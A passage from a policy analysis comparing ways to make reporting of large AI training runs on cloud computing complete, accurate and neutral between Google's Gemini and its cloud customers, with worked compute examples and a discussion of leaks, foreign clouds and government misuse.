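Commerce proposed the first half of this in September 2024, in a separate rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required American companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security every quarter whether they had conducted, or planned to conduct within six months, a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and whether they owned or had acquired a very large computing cluster. Companies would then have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about training, security, ownership of the weights and safety test results. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could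 stop.

The bureau expected at most 15 companies to exceed the thresholds and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year. At the lawyer's rate above, that would cost the whole industry less than $800,000 a year.

Under the quarterly schedule, a company could finish training a model before the bureau heard about it. Suppose a company decided on 20 January, five days after one deadline, to train a model, and began on 1 February. With 22,000 Ironwoods, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take 57 days and finish on 30 March. The bureau would first hear of it at the next deadline, on 15 April.

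Under the two 2024 proposals, American developers would have written their own reports, but a competitor could have written the reports on foreign developers. The September proposal never became final.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations, or once the developer knows that it will. The duty has applied since August 2025 to models put on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A run on 22,000 Ironwoods passes 10^25 operations on its third day. Google and the Paris laboratory therefore owe the Commission the same notice, which is closer to a single standard than anything in American law. The Commission can also update the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out. But the act does not require the cloud provider to file a matching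 record.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers. It does not require developers to announce the start of a training run, so it would not replace the reports in the 2024 proposal.

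The nearest federal substitute is a voluntary accord that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that in December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

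These auditors will examine whether a company's controls on its own models work, but they have no stated role in checking how Google treats cloud customers. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal duty and that the auditors have no deadline. Each company also hires its own auditor, and Amazon and Microsoft, Google's largest cloud rivals, did not sign. Still, an auditor already inside Google could, at little extra cost, certify the size of Gemini's training runs and inspect the information barrier.

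A full version of developer reporting would add the provider's record:

1. The developer tells Commerce about a planned run and receives a reference number.
2. The provider may not supply enough chips for a covered run until the developer gives it that number.
3. Each month the provider sends Commerce the type of chip, the number of chips and the hours of use.
4. Commerce compares the two records and asks the developer about any large difference.

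If customers filed their own reports, Google would no longer have to ask a competitor about its plans or its security breaches. A provider that left out a customer would also be much more likely to get caught, because the customer's own filing would reveal the omission. The provider in the earlier example, which weighs fines against revenue, reported every customer once the chance of getting caught passed 25 percent.

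The developer's duty to report also does not depend on which company counts as the provider. A laboratory that leased or bought its TPUs would still have to file a report, though Commerce might have no cloud record to compare it with.

### A third party that checks customers

An independent firm could take over the identity checks. The customer would send its ownership documents and plans to an accredited verifier, which would file with Commerce and issue a certificate. Google would see how many chips the customer was cleared for and until when, but not the documents.

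*Verifying The Stack* (2026), a white paper from the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, proposes making third-party oversight a permanent part of the rules for AI deployment. The paper discloses its authors' interest in the proposal and leaves open the difficult questions of accreditation, conflicts of interest and liability. If customers choose and pay the verifier, they have reason to pick a lenient one, so it would be better for Commerce to assign verifiers. Under the remote access rule, Google could rely on a verifier's certificate instead of asking its own questions only if Commerce allowed it.

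The third party could also be another government. Heim and colleagues suggest agreements under which American providers report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, provided the two governments share some information. A French agency would then hold the Paris laboratory's file. This might reassure the laboratory, but Google would still have to write the report unless the laboratory filed it directly.

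Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global registry that tracks advanced chips from the factory to the organization using them, so that governments could pause large training runs worldwide. For the narrower problem here, a registry would help Commerce find TPUs that Google had sold or leased, but it would not show what anyone did with them.

An outside verifier would apply the same standard to all customers and keep their plans from Google. But Google would still meter their usage, and the verifier would become another company that holds many developers' secrets.

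### Proving a total without showing the run

Confidential computing uses a sealed area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment. The operator of the machine is not supposed to be able to read the code or data inside. The processor can also sign a statement about what ran there, using a secret key built into the hardware. A signed usage record could work in four steps:

1. A small program in the sealed area counts the operations in a training run.
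2. At the end, the hardware signs the total.
3. The developer sends the signed total to Commerce.
4. Commerce checks the signature with the chipmaker's public key.

Commerce would learn that the run used 2 × 10^26 operations without seeing the model's design, data or weights. Google could prove the size of a Gemini run in the same way. In principle, the method could also show that a developer had done a required safety test, which billing records cannot show.

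Chips with trusted execution environments have been on sale for several years. Heim and colleagues reported in 2024 that Nvidia's H100 and data center processors from AMD and Intel included them. But developers had not yet fully validated the technique for checking AI work, and researchers had studied proofs about training less than proofs about finished models. One proposed method for verifying training data still required the developer to share sensitive data with the verifier. In 2025 Al Ramiah and colleagues still considered some hardware-based controls unready for deployment. As of December 2026, signed training totals seem promising as a research project but not ready for a regulator to require in 2027.

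The customer has to trust whoever makes the chip and controls its keys, and Google designs the TPU. A Google chip's signature on the record of a Gemini run is therefore weak evidence that Google is honest. An independent company might have to supply the part that signs the record, or inspect Google's design.

Google also physically possesses the machines in its cloud, so it is well placed to carry out attacks that require access to the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published one such attack, TEE.fail, which extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems using cheap equipment attached to a server's memory.

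Even with perfect confidential computing, Google would still know the number of chips, the hours and the power consumption. Confidential computing would make the total more accurate but would not hide the timing of a rival's run.

### Separating the cloud from the laboratory

The most drastic design would split Google's cloud and its AI laboratory into separate companies with different owners. The Gemini team would then rent TPUs under a contract, so a rule about customers would cover it automatically. The cloud company would also no longer have a stake in protecting Gemini launches.

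Heim and colleagues suggest that governments could license cloud providers, require enough independence between providers and their customers, and use antitrust law to limit the partnerships with the strongest incentives for false reporting. They do not go as far as proposing to break up Google. They also suggest a whistleblower scheme, which would be far quicker to set up than the other measures.

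Separating Google's cloud business from Gemini would be very expensive and might take years of litigation. Google designs its chips alongside the models that run on them, and two companies would have to replace that cooperation with contracts. The new cloud company would probably still depend on Gemini for a large share of its revenue, so it would have a reason to favor Gemini over smaller customers. It may also report too little if the government rarely checks. Concern about neutral reporting seems too narrow to justify a breakup by itself, though competition authorities might have other reasons.

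### The seven designs compared

| Design | Complete | Accurate | One standard for customers | Same standard for Google | No competitive use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | No | No | Partly | No | Mostly | Low |
| Automatic filing | Mostly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Low |
| Gemini on the same form | No | No | No | Yes | No | Low |
| Developer's report and provider's record | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Low to moderate |
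| Third-party verifier | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Moderate |
| Signed usage records | No | Yes, for the total | No | Partly | No | High for now |
| Separate companies | No | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Very high |

Each entry shows how far the design alone would fix a weakness in the 2024 proposal. Developer reporting does best because developers write the report instead of Google. But it doesn't change Google's metering, so it works much better with an information barrier.

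### Two runs on the same chips

Suppose the laboratory in Paris and Google each plan a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Each will use 22,000 Ironwoods at 40 percent utilization, starting on 1 April. As in the earlier example, that gives about 4.05 × 10^19 operations per second:

2 × 10^26 ÷ (4.05 × 10^19) = about 4.9 million seconds, or 57 days

This example assumes that the September 2024 timetable for developer reporting also applies to foreign customers of American clouds. The laboratory and Google have both settled on their plans by mid-January. On 1 March, the laboratory signs its contract and Google assigns chips to Gemini. Both runs end on 28 May.

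| Rule | What the government learns about the Paris run | What the government learns about Google's run | What the Gemini team can learn about the Paris run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2024 proposal alone | Google's full report by 16 March | Nothing | The laboratory's plans and Google's measurements |
| With an information barrier | The same | Nothing | Nothing, if the barrier covers the measurements and holds |
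| With Gemini on the same form | The same | Google's full report by 16 March | The laboratory's plans and Google's measurements |
| Developer reporting instead | The laboratory's notice by 15 January, its answers to questions, and Google's chip-hours | Google's notice by 15 January and its answers to questions | Google's measurements, but not the laboratory's plans |

The two designs fix different problems, so adopting one does not reduce the need for the other. The barrier keeps the Gemini team from learning that a rival laboratory expects to finish on 28 May, but the government still sees only the rival's run and not an identical Gemini run. Reporting Gemini's runs on the same form lets the government see both, but the Gemini team can still read the laboratory's file.

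With developer reporting, Commerce can check the laboratory's answer. At full speed, 22,000 Ironwoods could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in 57 days, so a claim of 2 × 10^26 implies a plausible 40 percent utilization. If the laboratory claimed 8 × 10^25 to stay under the threshold, the implied utilization would be only 16 percent. Few developers would waste that much of a $60 million booking, so Commerce would have good reason to ask about it.

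Google's own figure is harder to check, because Google supplies both records. The September 2024 proposal partly addressed this with its reports on large clusters. Suppose Google reports a cluster of 50,000 Ironwoods. The laboratory accounts for 22,000 and Gemini for another 22,000, which leaves 6,000. If Google had not declared its own run, 28,000 chips would be unexplained, and Commerce could ask how they were being used. Google could reply that they were answering Gemini users' questions. An outside auditor with access to the power records could test that claim, because training uses electricity differently from answering questions.

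Commerce could combine developer reporting, an information barrier and an audit of Google's figures without any new technology. It would then learn about both runs, and the Gemini team should learn nothing about the laboratory's plans or progress.

### Cost, leaks, foreign clouds and misuse

Cloud companies would probably object first to the cost. Commerce assumed in the Federal Register that a firm could write its identification program in 80 hours for $9,440, which seems far too low for a company like Google. But a system that covers only very large runs would affect perhaps a few dozen companies, all of which can spend tens of millions of dollars on computing.

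A central record of every large training run would attract spies and thieves. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting such information in September 2024, it called the data "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to store it. The best protection is to collect less. Commerce needs to know who is training, how large the run is and when it will happen, but it could leave detailed descriptions of a laboratory's security with the laboratory and inspect them there. It could also keep developers' reports and providers' chip-hours in separate systems under reference numbers, so that a thief who broke into one would not get both.

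Foreign developers could also leave for clouds outside the United States. Heim and colleagues warn that some countries might advertise weaker oversight to attract business, much as Ireland has used low corporate taxes. But developers have few alternatives for the largest runs, because a handful of American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Heim and colleagues also describe a "club approach", in which countries would need to adopt similar oversight to get advanced chips. This could hurt American chipmakers, and it works only while the United States and its allies control the supply. Developer reporting should drive away fewer customers than the 2024 proposal would have, because a laboratory in Paris may be less reluctant to share its plans with a regulator than with Google.

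The hardest objection to answer is that the government might misuse the information. Reports that bypass Google show officials every developer's plans, and American officials have recently shown how much power they have over individual companies. In June 2026 the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. It later declined to publish its framework for evaluating new models, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot easily use it to judge the June decision, though officials may have had good reasons for that decision.

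The agency that receives the reports may not be independent either. Staff at the Commerce Department's center for AI standards were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The confidentiality law behind the September 2024 proposal also let the president release the information after deciding that withholding it would be "contrary to the national defense".

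A foreign laboratory has even more reason to worry. Heim and colleagues expect governments to have strong incentives to misuse any access an oversight system gives them, and note that in 2022 the American government used a surveillance law to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts.

Congress could reduce the danger by limiting what officials may do with the reports and making it a crime to pass them to a competitor. Developers would also need a way to challenge decisions based on the reports. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* calls for written reasons, a specified way to get any restriction lifted, and an appeal to a different government authority. Having developers file the reports themselves would at least make such an appeal practical, because they would know what their reports contained.
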